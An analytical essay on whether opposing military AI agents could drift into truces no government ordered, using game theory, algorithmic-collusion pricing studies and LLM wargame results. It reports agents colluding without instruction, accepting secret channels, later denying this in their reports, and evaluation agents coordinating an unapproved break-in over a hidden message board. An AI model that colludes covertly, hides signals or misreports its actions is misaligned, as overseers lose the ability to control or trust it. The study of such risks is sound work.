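The same penalty can help the governments if they face a prisoner's dilemma themselves. With the river payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, taking 1 point from each agent for pressing lowers the agents' threshold from 0.5 to 0.25, and a truce gives each government 3 points a turn instead of 1. The logs would look the same in both cases, so nobody could tell the harmful truce from the helpful one without knowing what the governments wanted.

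It is hard to say which case is more common in war. Oye repeats political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that anyone who sees a conflict should suspect Deadlock before asking why the parties missed a shared interest. Governments that keep attacking when they could stop may plausibly be in Deadlock. But two governments may also keep fighting because neither dares to stop first, in which case a truce that neither ordered would benefit both.

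### When a quiet night looks like an attack

The formula so far assumes that each side sees the other's moves correctly. Suppose instead that on each quiet turn there is a 0.1 chance that a stray drone or a faulty sensor makes a hold look like an attack, and that the alarm ends the truce on both banks. Compare everything with mutual pressing, which pays P a turn. Keeping the truce adds R − P tonight, and adds it again next turn if no alarm has gone off, so its extra value is (R − P)/(1 − 0.9δ). Breaking the truce adds T − P once. The truce is worth keeping if

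0.9δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For the agents with the 1-point penalty, the threshold rises only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.74, but the truce becomes much shorter. It lasts ten turns on average before the first false alarm, after which the rule makes both agents press permanently. If false alarms came on more than one quiet turn in three, no truce could last at any δ.

Missed attacks also weaken restraint, because an agent has less reason to hold if it expects its attack to go unnoticed. Keppo and colleagues worked out this case for their sellers, assuming no false alarms. By their formula, the threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.80 if each of the cautious agents notices only half of the other's attacks.

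Pressing permanently after one false alarm is wasteful. Green and Porter (1984) studied a more forgiving rule in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. In their model, firms agree to restrict output but can't see how much their rivals produce. They see only the market price, which falls when a firm cheats or when demand is weak. Whenever the price drops below an agreed trigger, all firms return to competitive output for a fixed number of periods and then resume colluding. Weak demand can therefore start a price war even though no firm ever cheats.

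The firms in the model can work out that no rival had a reason to cheat and that low demand must have caused the low price. Fighting the price war is still rational, because each firm expects the others to fight and would lose by holding back alone. And if firms ignored low prices, cheating would become profitable.

The same rule would suit the cautious agents. If δ is 0.9 and one quiet turn in ten brings a false alarm, four turns of mutual pressing after each alarm are enough to deter a real attack. The agents would then stay quiet for ten turns on average, fight for four and go quiet again. A general staff that saw regular bursts of shelling might wrongly conclude that its agent was doing its job. Green and Porter criticised the equivalent mistake in economics, where people took repeated price wars as proof that attempts to collude kept failing.

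Their model fits the river imperfectly. Every firm sees the same price, so they all know when a price war has begun. On a front, one agent may detect an attack that never happened, and the other would then take the reprisal for an unprovoked attack. The two might never agree on when four turns were up. Green and Porter also thought that a scheme this complicated probably needed an explicit agreement, although a tacit one was logically possible.

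A line of communication could help two agents clear up a false alarm, but it could also weaken their truce. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) observed that a threat of punishment that would hurt both sides is hard to believe if they can talk after a breach. Both would gain by skipping the punishment, and a player who expects forgiveness has less to fear from cheating. Farrell and Maskin showed that in many games the possibility of renegotiation strictly limits how much cooperation the players can sustain.

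### Truces with a known end

Suppose both agents know that the front will close after 20 turns. On turn 20, neither can be punished later, so each does best by pressing. On turn 19, each knows that the other will press on the next turn whatever happens, so holding brings no later benefit and both press again. The same reasoning applies to turn 18 and every earlier turn. As Fudenberg and Maskin note, a prisoner's dilemma with a known, fixed end has only one equilibrium, in which both players defect every time.

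That argument implies that a government could end an unwanted truce by giving its agent a closing date. The enemy's agent would have to know the date too, though, and wars rarely have one. Oye observes that every series of dealings in international politics ends eventually, but governments don't usually know which round will be the last.

A little doubt about the opponent can also save the truce. Suppose West's agent thinks there is some chance that East's agent follows a fixed rule of holding until the other side presses, even on the last turn. It assumes that East will otherwise press every time. Under the river payoffs, with n turns left, holding until the last turn beats pressing from the start if the chance is at least 1/(2n − 1). That is one in three with two turns left, but less than 3 per cent with 20. Software that follows a fixed rule is plausible, so two agents may have better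 grounds for this doubt than two generals would. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a more general version, in which even an ordinary player holds for most of the game to keep up a reputation for following such a rule.

Fudenberg and Maskin interpret the experiments as showing that people often cooperate in long games with a known end. Researchers have also looked for deadline effects in AI models during simulated crises. The unravelling argument also does not apply if the reward for attacking a quiet enemy is only 2 points, because neither agent then gains by breaking the truce, even on the last night.

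### Chicken, shifting power and the decisive blow

In some crises, mutual pressing is the worst outcome for both sides. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that the game then becomes Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The river game would become Chicken if holding alone gave 1 point and mutual pressing gave 0, as might happen when both sides have nuclear weapons. An agent whose rival presses would then do better by holding, so its threat to press forever would no longer be believable.

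In theory, another way to punish a breach would be to make the guilty side hold while the other presses. The guilty side would then get 1 point a turn, and the threshold would be (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. But each agent would need to expect the other to accept this punishment. Oye, citing Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, notes that repetition can make matters worse in Chicken, because a driver may refuse to swerve today to make the other swerve tomorrow. Jervis lists the tactics that work in this game, including binding oneself to stand firm and pretending not to understand the situation. Oye adds that a strategy of responding in kind can still support restraint if the other side believes it.

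The formula also assumes that choices on one turn don't change the payoffs on later turns, which Oye considers quite restrictive. The assumption fails on the river, because the quiet lets brigades leave and dig in elsewhere. Suppose East's gain from a surprise attack starts at 5 and grows by 1 point with each quiet turn. East's threshold is then 0.5 on the first turn, 0.6 on the second, 0.67 on the third and 0.71 on the fourth. If δ is 0.7, it is below the threshold by the fourth turn, so East will attack then at the latest. If both agents can foresee this deadline, the truce unravels from the start. An agent that doesn't track the enemy's growing strength may carry on with the truce and lose heavily when it ends.

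A first attack that decides the war also changes the calculation. In the formula, P is what the attacker gets on every turn after breaking the truce. If the attack cripples the enemy, P may be 2.5 points instead of 1, which raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8. If P is 3 or more, the attacker goes unpunished, and no value of δ will sustain the truce. Oye therefore treats a surprise attack, where the attacker has the advantage, as close to a game that the parties play only once.

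Fear has a similar effect. Jervis argues that states that could be destroyed by a single blow have reason to attack at the slightest provocation, while states that can survive being cheated can wait and see. He recommends inspection and dividing large bargains into a series of small ones, so that each side risks little at every step. Nightly shelling along a static front already consists of small steps. By this reasoning, an unintended truce is more likely there than in a crisis where either side could win by striking first, although most governments would welcome a truce more in such a crisis.

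### Choosing an agent's goals to influence the enemy

In the penalty example, each government thought only about how its own agent would behave. A government may also choose its agent's goals for their effect on the opponent, which economists call strategic delegation. Schelling discussed the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A government that might shrink from carrying out a threat can make the threat more believable by openly handing the decision to a commander known to be willing.

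Suppose that in the Chicken game West gives its agent a bonus of 2 points for every press. That agent now gets 7 for pressing alone, 3 if both hold, 2 if both press and 1 for holding alone, so it presses whatever East does. If East knows this, its agent does best by holding, and the western government gets 5 points a turn without a collision. But if East gives its agent the same bonus, both agents press every turn and both governments get 0, the lowest payoff in the game.

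Economists found a similar trap in business. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd showed in 1987 that when firms compete over how much to produce, each owner gains by rewarding managers partly for sales. Managers paid this way produce more, and rivals who know this produce less. When all the owners do it, output rises and profits fall. When firms compete over price instead, owners gain by discouraging sales, which makes managers less aggressive and keeps prices up. So whether a tougher or a softer agent serves its principal better depends on how the opponent responds to toughness.

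Governments can also choose softness deliberately in war. Two governments in a true prisoner's dilemma could each penalise its own agent for attacking, so that the agents can keep a truce more easily. The mandates might be identical to those in the harmful example, but the governments would have intended the result.

A mandate can influence the opponent in advance only if it is visible and hard to change. Military mandates are usually secret, and a government can rewrite one overnight. Collina and colleagues cite research in which pricing programs gain power over their rivals because their owners can't update them often. The American plan to adopt new models quickly would weaken this effect, since an enemy has little reason to rely on behavior that may soon change. A secret mandate could still contribute to an unintended truce, because the enemy's agent needs only to stop shelling and observe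 how the other side responds.

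## Finding the ways two agents could reach an understanding

The repeated game shows when a truce could last, but not how two agents would get into one. The best evidence on that comes from markets. Two shops that both keep prices high resemble two agents that both hold their fire, since either shop could gain today by undercutting the other, just as either agent could by attacking. Economists have seen software keep prices high without being told to, sometimes through trial and error and sometimes through reasoning. Agents might also cooperate because they are copies of one model, or because they can send each other messages. The evidence comes from simulated markets, simple games, one study of petrol stations and one security incident, and none of it comes from armies.

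### Trial and error

Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with one number for each move it could make in each situation, and the number estimates how many points that move will bring in the long run. It usually makes the move with the highest number, but now and then it tries another at random. After each move it corrects the number it has just used. On the river, the "situation" could be what both sides did last night. If s is that situation, m the move, r the points the move brings and s′ the situation that follows, the correction is

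Q(s, m) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, m) + α × [r + δ × (highest Q in s′)],

where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly new experience replaces old.

Let the discount factor δ be 0.9 and the learning rate α be 0.15, and suppose that after a quiet night the western program rates holding and pressing equally, at 30 points. It presses with an attack and gets 5 points. If it has learned from earlier exchanges that an attack leads to lasting mutual shelling, which is worth 10 points, it values the attack at 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. Its rating for pressing drops to 0.85 × 30 + 0.15 × 14 = 27.6. Holding now has the higher rating, so the program goes back to it. The eastern program doesn't need a rule about revenge either. Its rating for shelling back rises while West is shelling, because it gets 1 point a night for shelling back and nothing for holding.

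*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the classic experiment, in which Q-learning programs set prices against one another in a simulated market. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. They punished a price cut for a limited time and then gradually returned to cooperation, whereas the patience formula assumes permanent punishment. The result held when firms differed in cost or demand, when the number of firms changed, and under several kinds of uncertainty.

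These programs learn slowly. When Keppo and colleagues trained some, they followed Calvano's rule and counted a program as finished only when its preferred price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. At one decision a night, that would take 274 years on the river. An army could train its program in a simulator instead, but any truce the program learned would be with a simulated enemy. Keppo and colleagues tested something similar by training Q-learning programs in pairs and then matching them with a language model they hadn't trained with. The new pairs never settled on a price within 1,000 rounds and ended close to the competitive level. The language model was both a new partner and a different kind of program, so the test can't separate the two causes, but it gives no reason to expect a truce learned in one army's simulator to hold with the other army's agent.

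The only field evidence here comes from petrol stations in Germany. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017, but nobody outside the companies knew which stations had adopted it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) therefore inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Stations that adopt software may also differ from their neighbours in other ways, so they used adoption decisions at brand headquarters to isolate the software's effect. In their 2020 working paper, they estimated that adoption raised profit margins by 9 per cent, but only at stations with a competitor nearby. In places with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software but rose by 28 per cent if both did.

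The pattern points to weaker competition, because software that was merely better at judging what drivers would pay should also have helped stations without competitors. This evidence is indirect, since prices don't show what the software was doing, and there is no direct proof that any station or software firm broke the law. For the river, the two-station result suggests that the risk depends on what both sides have delegated.

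High prices can also arise without collusion. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, simulated four power producers whose learning agents bid to supply a small grid. They trained the agents for 100,000 rounds in each of 18 versions of the market, then picked three suspicious cases and forced one agent to pursue immediate profit. In two of the cases, the others lowered their bids, that agent's profits fell, and bids then rose again. In the third case, prices were also above the competitive level, but the others did not punish the agent. The more likely cause was the grid's limited lines, which protected some producers from competition.

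Seredyński and Tsaousoglou then retrained the agents with very little memory and almost no weight on the future. The punishment disappeared, as the theory predicts, but the agents did not generally bid lower. So even in the two cases that looked like collusion, the grid probably accounted for part of the high price.

This experiment is hard to apply to war for two reasons. First, demand, costs and power lines stayed fixed throughout, so the agents had only each other's behaviour to learn about. Second, although each agent bid on its own information, training could draw on information from the whole market to keep the learning stable, and two enemy armies would not train their agents together.

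### Reasoning from general instructions

A language model doesn't need 100,000 rounds, because it has already learned about rivals, retaliation and price wars from its training text. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave each of two competing firms a language-model agent and told it in ordinary words to maximise long-term profit. The instructions did not mention cooperation or retaliation, or that the competitor was a program. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales. The pairs quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. In the August 2026 revision, the result also held for GPT-5.2, a much newer model than those in the original experiments.

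Fish and colleagues found that changing a few lines of the agents' instructions affected how high the prices went. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price could sell more. Both produced high prices, but with the first the firms earned nearly as much as a monopolist would have. Similarly, an officer who adds a sentence about preserving the force for later operations to an agent's mandate may not realise that it makes a truce more likely.

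The agents also wrote out their reasoning, and the ones with higher prices wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether the reasoning affected the prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with notes about avoiding a price war, and let it continue, and prices rose substantially. A statistical analysis also suggested that agents answered a competitor's low price with low prices of their own for several rounds, though this response faded over time. That looks like conditional restraint, although nobody knows what in the training text produces it.

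To test how easily the arrangement breaks, Keppo and colleagues changed one thing at a time and ran each condition ten times. The agents in this table were versions of DeepSeek-R1, an openly published model, except where Q-learning is mentioned.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level | Average rounds to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% | 195 |
| Two impatient agents | about 0% | 159 |
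| One patient, one impatient | 10% | 141 |
| One agent cannot see the other's past prices | 7% | 151 |
| Three patient agents | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient agents | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient agents | 3% | did not settle in 1,000 |
| Patient agent and fixed Q-learning program | 2% | did not settle in 1,000 |
| Patient agent and Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% | did not settle in 1,000 |
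| Larger and smaller versions of the model, both patient | 21% | 458 |

The time to settle includes 100 rounds in which prices had to stay close together. Excluding those, two patient agents typically needed about 95 rounds to settle. At one decision a night on the river, that would take about three months.

The percentages all use $1.47 as the competitive price, which is right for two sellers but too high for three, four or five, because more sellers would push the competitive price down. The study's own demand formula gives about $1.31 for five sellers, so their final price of $1.51 was about 15 per cent above the competitive price, not 3 per cent. Adding sellers did make the arrangement weaker and slower to form, but the table overstates how much it weakened.

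When a patient agent was paired with an impatient one, the price fell only about halfway to the competitive level, although the patience threshold implies that one impatient seller should be enough to rule out collusion. With GPT-5-mini, a more capable model that Keppo and colleagues ran five times per condition, a mixed pair kept prices 36 per cent above the competitive level, compared with 57 per cent for two patient agents. A government that makes only its own agent impatient might therefore weaken a truce without ending it.

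The GPT-5-mini agents also did not behave like careful calculators when both were impatient. A seller who cares only about today's profit should charge $1.47 in this market, but these agents charged about $1.05 for units that cost them $1 each. The equivalent on the river would be an agent that attacks even on nights when its own score favours holding.

Mixing different kinds of program disrupted coordination the most in these tests. The language model pushed toward a stable price, while the Q-learning program kept jumping between prices. But Fish and colleagues report that their result holds when the two firms use different pricing programs, so the effect may depend on which programs are paired. Pairing two related models of different sizes had little effect on the price. The larger model tended to set a price and the smaller one came to follow it, so buying a different version of the enemy's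 model may not prevent a truce.

Telling the agents not to collude produced conflicting results. When Keppo and colleagues gave this instruction to two patient GPT-5-mini sellers, the sellers cut their prices to $1.04. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 agents still tended to collude after a similar instruction. The models and prompts differed, so either result could be the exception. A military ban on understandings with the enemy could fail in the same two ways, with the agent either continuing to hold its fire or attacking when a sensible commander would wait.

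### How language models play the river game

Prices can vary by a cent at a time, whereas the agents on the river can only hold or press. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) used a game closer to the river case, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They entered language models in seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, mostly against ten fixed strategies. One of these was tit for tat, which holds on the first turn and then copies the opponent's last move. Each model saw the payoffs, its history with the current opponent and the chance that the match would end after each turn, then had to give its reasons and choose a move. The tournaments produced nearly 32,000 decisions.

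The chance of ending was 10, 25 or 75 per cent, depending on the tournament, which makes δ 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. Only the last is below the threshold of 0.5, so in theory a lasting truce is possible in the first two conditions but not in the third. Payne and Alloui-Cros found that the models played differently as the chance of ending changed, and that their reasons often referred to this chance and to the opponent's likely strategy.

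The companies' models also had recognisable styles. Google's Gemini exploited opponents that kept cooperating and retaliated against those that didn't. OpenAI's models went on cooperating and did badly among hostile opponents. Anthropic's Claude was the quickest to resume cooperating, even after an opponent had exploited it. If these differences carried over to the battlefield, the outcome would depend on which model each side used. Two forgiving agents might settle into a truce, but a forgiving agent facing a ruthless one would lose ground without reaching an agreement.

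One decision that Payne and Alloui-Cros quote shows how a model can misread its opponent. Gemini noted that its opponent had defected twice in three moves and that the match had a 25 per cent chance of ending each turn, and concluded that it should go for short-term points. But the opponent was a forgiving version of tit for tat, which never defects unless the other player has just done so, so its two defections must have been replies to Gemini's own. Cooperation was also still worthwhile at those odds. Gemini had considered the right factors but mistook retaliation for hostility, as human commanders do.

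These results are weak evidence about any particular army's agent. The models were small and are now old (the newest were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash), and each main condition ran only once. The game is also one of the most discussed in social science, so the models may have memorised answers. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the random endings and unfamiliar opponents made such answers of little use. That is plausible for the individual moves, but less convincing as a guide to war, where the agent has no table of payoffs.

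### When both sides run the same model

Suppose both armies have built their agents on the same openly published model. Each agent might reason that the other will reach the same decision tonight because it thinks the same way. Then either both hold and get 3 points each, or both press and get 1 each, so holding is better. The argument works even if the front will close tomorrow, because it doesn't depend on patience or the threat of reprisals.

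Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, called this kind of reasoning superrationality in his *Scientific American* column in 1983. He tested it on twenty friends, using the river payoffs in dollars. Each friend chose one move to play against all nineteen others. If all of them had cooperated, each would have earned $57. Fourteen defected, even though they were clever and knew the other players were too. They earned $43 each, and the six who cooperated earned $15 each.

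Two copies of a model should do better, but they don't have to match perfectly. Let q be the chance that the other agent makes the same move. Holding is then worth 3q, and pressing is worth q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q. Holding is at least as good if

3q ≥ 5 − 4q, which means q ≥ 5/7, or about 0.71.

Many philosophers reject the calculation. They argue that the two agents decide separately, so West's decision can't change East's, and whatever East has decided, West gets more by pressing. West's choice is only evidence of what East will do, and they think it is a mistake to choose a move because it would be evidence of something good. David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this is the same dispute as Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to base a choice on what it reveals about a prediction it cannot influence. Philosophers haven't settled the dispute, but a military planner more urgently needs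 to know which argument a given model will follow.

The answer seems to vary between models. Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues put questions of this type to a range of models in 2024 and found large differences in attitude. More capable models leaned towards treating their own choice as evidence. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), Long and Teplica tested how models act in a game rather than how they answer questions. The models played a repeated game in which each player decides how much to pay into a shared pot, and were told that they were playing either another AI agent or themselves. What they were told changed how much they cooperated, raising cooperation in some cases and lowering it in others.

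Copies can cooperate even if the philosophical question stays unsettled. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz imagined players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code. One such program holds if the other program's code is identical to its own and presses otherwise. If both sides submit it, both hold. If one side secretly submits a different program, the other side's program presses, and the side that switched gets at most 1 point. Neither side can gain by switching, even in a game with a single turn.

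An army is unlikely to show the enemy its code, and even agents built on the same model are different programs, each with its own mandate, maps, tools and memory. Fish and colleagues changed their agents' prices with a few lines of text, so two agents built on one model could easily disagree often enough to fall below the 5/7 threshold. The pricing results also don't show superrationality, because Fish and colleagues never told their agents what kind of opponent they faced.

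*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* raises a simpler concern, that decisions by the same or similar agents may not be independent. Two copies may both hold tonight only because they share a habit from training. That would be parallel caution, not an agreement, but it could still lead to conditional restraint, as the rain did in the trenches.

### What agents do with a private channel

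In the study by Zeng and Rudzicz, most models accepted a secret line to another player. An agent that accepted had to choose a partner, and the line opened only if the partner agreed. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer, but only 30 per cent of the alliances it sought formed, largely because it kept choosing Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused. One unwilling agent is likewise enough to prevent an understanding between rival armies.

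Four small open models then kept playing with the line open. In the bluffing game, each player lays cards face down and says what they are, and the next player may challenge the claim. After the line opened, the future allies' challenge rate fell from almost 98 per cent to about 31 per cent, and their average score rose from about 10 points a game to 32. Of the 1,869 messages they exchanged, 74 per cent included a promise not to challenge the partner. Nobody had told them to make such promises over this line, and they arrived at the non-aggression pact because it raised their scores.

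The instructions also affected what the models accepted. When Zeng and Rudzicz stopped telling the models to maximise their points, GPT-4.1 still accepted the private line every time, but its acceptance of another secret advantage, a strategic hint, fell from 100 to 14 per cent. Warnings about the ethics of the offer cut acceptance to 16 per cent or less in all but one of the larger models. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted offers in neutral wording that they refused when the wording described them as unfair. In tests where only their public report was visible, some later denied having accepted. A headquarters that relies on its agent's own reports should be more troubled by these denials than by the acceptance.

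All of these agents used a channel that the researchers had provided, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used a message board that nobody had approved. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

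Those agents came from one company and were taking part in the same evaluation, so the incident resembles agents in one army covering for each other more than enemies reaching an agreement. But it undermines the assumption that agents can't coordinate unless someone gives them a way to talk. Enemies are also in contact through open radio, intrusions into each other's networks and the fighting itself. Agents could hide signals in ordinary-looking messages or actions, which would make a bargain harder for either headquarters to notice.

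### How far a military crisis resembles these markets

Critics of the pricing research say that small, simple simulations make collusion look easier than it is. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* replies that collusion should be even easier in real markets, because they have predictable seasons, steady demand and the same competitors year after year. That may be true of petrol, but the argument applies poorly to a military crisis, which has few of those features, and only partly to a long static front.

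| Condition in the price experiments | Long static front | Short crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Few players, usually two | Shared, unless allies command their own sectors | Mostly shared |
| Many rounds, from about a hundred to 100,000 or more | Partly shared, with 365 nightly decisions a year | Lacking |
| Stable payoffs, with fixed costs and demand | Partly shared, until troops move or supplies run out | Lacking |
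| Visible moves, usually exact prices after every round | Shared for shelling, less so for troop movements | Often lacking |
| Cheap mistakes, at the cost of a little profit | Lacking, because a bad night costs lives | Lacking, and one mistake may decide the war |
| Both agents have the same kind of goal | Uncertain, because mandates are secret | Uncertain |

A crisis has so few rounds that the two sides have almost no chance to reach an understanding by trial and error. This matters less for language models, which can apply what they learned in training from the first turn, and agents that can exchange messages might agree on terms in an afternoon. Unstable payoffs are a harder problem. An agent can keep to an understanding only while it can still tell what it would lose by breaking it, and in a crisis that may change from one decision to the next.

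## Reading the evidence from simulated crises

Simulated crises resemble war more closely than pricing experiments do. Language models play national leaders, choose moves turn by turn, and can escalate to nuclear war. Most researchers use these simulations to study how far models escalate. An unintended agreement is easy to miss in their results, because agents that are each cautious on their own can keep violence just as low. Readers therefore also need to check whether rival agents held back from each other and whether each agent's restraint depended on the other's.

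### The wargames of 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a game that later researchers have reused. Eight nations, each with its own history and aims, spend 14 simulated days choosing from 27 actions. Each action has an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear attack. In each run, one model plays all eight nations. Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, and started runs from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack.

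According to the summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), all five models escalated at the start and none de-escalated over the two weeks. The jumps in escalation followed no predictable pattern. The worst results came from a version of GPT-4 without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training stage in which people rate a model's answers and the developer rewards the kind they prefer.

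All eight nations ran on the same model, so its copies had a chance to cooperate in this game, but they did not reduce the violence. However, the scores are averages over the nations, so they would not show whether two nations had left each other alone for the full two weeks while the other six fought.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario significantly affected the models' choices. Few later studies have such a human baseline. However, the experts and the models both played the American side, so there was no rival agent to reciprocate restraint.

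*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 crisis simulations that tested how readily GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 would harm civilians. Drinkall's index of expected civilian casualties rose from an average of 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. If the rivals had been settling into a truce, the average should have fallen, but the index measures the targets a model chose, not how the two sides responded to each other.

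### A tournament that hardly rewards a truce

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), published in February, reports the most detailed of these simulations. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

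On each turn, a model assesses the situation and its opponent, then predicts the opponent's next move. It then announces an intended action and separately chooses its actual one, which can differ. Both sides move at once and see each other's announcement and action only afterwards. The models choose from an escalation ladder of 30 options with hidden values. Complete surrender is −95, a return of all forces to their starting positions is 0, all-out conventional war is 100, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities is 1,000.

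The side that chooses the higher action gains territory in proportion to the gap. A side wins outright if it leads by 5 points. Otherwise, the side that is ahead when time runs out wins.

These rules matter to anyone looking for truces. If both sides send their forces home, the gap is zero and the border stays where it is. If both order artillery strikes, the gap is also zero and the border also stays where it is. In the terms of the repeated game, holding together (R) earns the same as pressing together (P), so the threshold for a lasting truce becomes

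δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 1.

No agent can meet that condition in a game that is going to end. The calculation is only approximate, because fighting wears down both armies and a side might want to save its forces for later. But territory decided the winner, and a truce gave neither side more of it. A ceasefire also couldn't end the game, which stopped only with a knockout, a surrender, simultaneous all-out nuclear attacks or the turn limit.

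So if truces were rare in this tournament, their rarity is only weak evidence about the river, where quiet raises both agents' scores. If a truce did appear in the tournament, it would need an explanation other than the scores, such as a habit from training or the wording of the scenario.

### What the headline numbers count

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games, or 20 of the 21. The exception must be GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went further than announcing that it was considering using nuclear weapons.

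The 95 per cent figure covers every move with a value of 450 or more, which includes two threats of strategic attack (850 and 950) as well as actual strikes. Three times in the tournament, a model made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the share of games with a real strike may be slightly lower. Nuclear use was also much rarer per move than per game. According to an appendix, 28 of roughly 650 moves were at this level, leaving out those on a game's last turn.

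No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, including the one most relevant here, which is to stop military activity and propose a ceasefire. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they expected any concession to ruin their reputation. A simpler explanation is the scoring, because a concession widens the gap and loses more territory than going back to the starting positions. Models chose to go back 45 times. The paper does not report how often both sides did so on the same turn, which is the closest thing in the game to a truce.

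Nuclear moves seldom made the other side back down. The opponent de-escalated 25 per cent of the time after any nuclear-level move, including mere announcements. After a move at the level of actual use, it did so 18 per cent of the time according to the main text and 14 per cent according to an appendix. Payne's models also made 285 explicit threats of the kind a truce depends on ("if you do this, we will do that"), and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27 per cent of them.

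Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games, but Payne built them into the program, so this figure does not measure the models' own mistakes. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level move, the program had a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a move one to three rungs higher. The chance depended on the risk of miscalculation the model had reported. This rule caused two of the tournament's three all-out nuclear attacks. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and a series of tactical strikes in the other. Some of the paper's footnotes still list both attacks as its choices. Gemini chose the third attack. Payne also distinguishes the accidents from the deliberate attack in *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a shorter account for general readers.

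The models' handling of accidents is more revealing. When an accident changed a side's move, only that side knew, and the program prompted it to consider saying so. No model ever told its opponent, although the agents could make a public statement every turn. They were competing for territory, so they had some reason to keep the enemy uncertain. But the opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression, and false alarms like these can end a truce.

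### When a model played itself

The three games of self-play are the natural place to look for cooperation between copies.

| Model on both sides | Crisis | Time limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Allies watch to see whether each leader stands firm | 40 turns | Ran all 40 turns, with nothing above a nuclear announcement |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | A rising power challenges the leading one | 40 turns | Knockout on turn 7 |
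| Gemini 3 Flash | A race for the last deposits of key minerals | 15 turns | Reported as 9 turns, with nuclear-level moves from turn 1 |

The length of the Gemini game is uncertain because the paper also quotes a remark from turn 16. The three models faced different crises and each played itself only once, so the table can't show how much of the contrast comes from the model.

GPT-5.2's game is the only one that resembles the quiet river. The side with orders to press for advantage was 0.30 points behind on turn 10 and 0.48 behind on turn 40. At that rate, the other side would have needed more than 700 more turns to win outright. Both leaders had been warned in the scenario that backing down would drive their allies away, so a government in the attacker's position would have had reason to complain.

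The steady border could mean either that the two sides were at peace or that their attacks were equal. The model's private reasoning suggests that it was avoiding a fight. On turn 5, one copy wrote that it wanted to avoid "a conventional fight on the opponent's terms" and to stay far from nuclear thresholds. It expected that an enemy with a larger army and a willingness to take risks would bear the losses better. It gave much the same reasons on turn 10.

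These reasons refer to the enemy's strength, not its restraint. GPT-5.2's other games are a better test because the opponent did not hold back. In the same alliance crisis, Claude had carried out a limited nuclear strike by turn 13, while GPT-5.2 was still only announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. It also went no further than this when it played against itself. The furthest it went against any opponent in that crisis was a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion. Across all its open-ended games, it kept choosing restraint when it was losing ground, and this never improved its position.

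GPT-5.2 mostly didn't change course sharply once Claude attacked, though it should have if it had been holding back because its opponent was. The 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2 therefore looks like parallel caution, in which each copy would have held back against almost any opponent. Payne also calls it mutual passivity.

Some doubt remains because GPT-5.2 also wrote that an attack would lead to a reply too damaging to risk, and fear of a reply is half of what holds a truce together. An unprovoked attack during the quiet period would have shown how the other copy responded. The accident rule could have produced one, but any accident would have pushed a move above the level of a nuclear announcement, and no move went above it, so the game must have had no accidents. Payne has put the full results online, so others can check whether one copy ever responded to a small escalation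 by the other and then de-escalated along with it.

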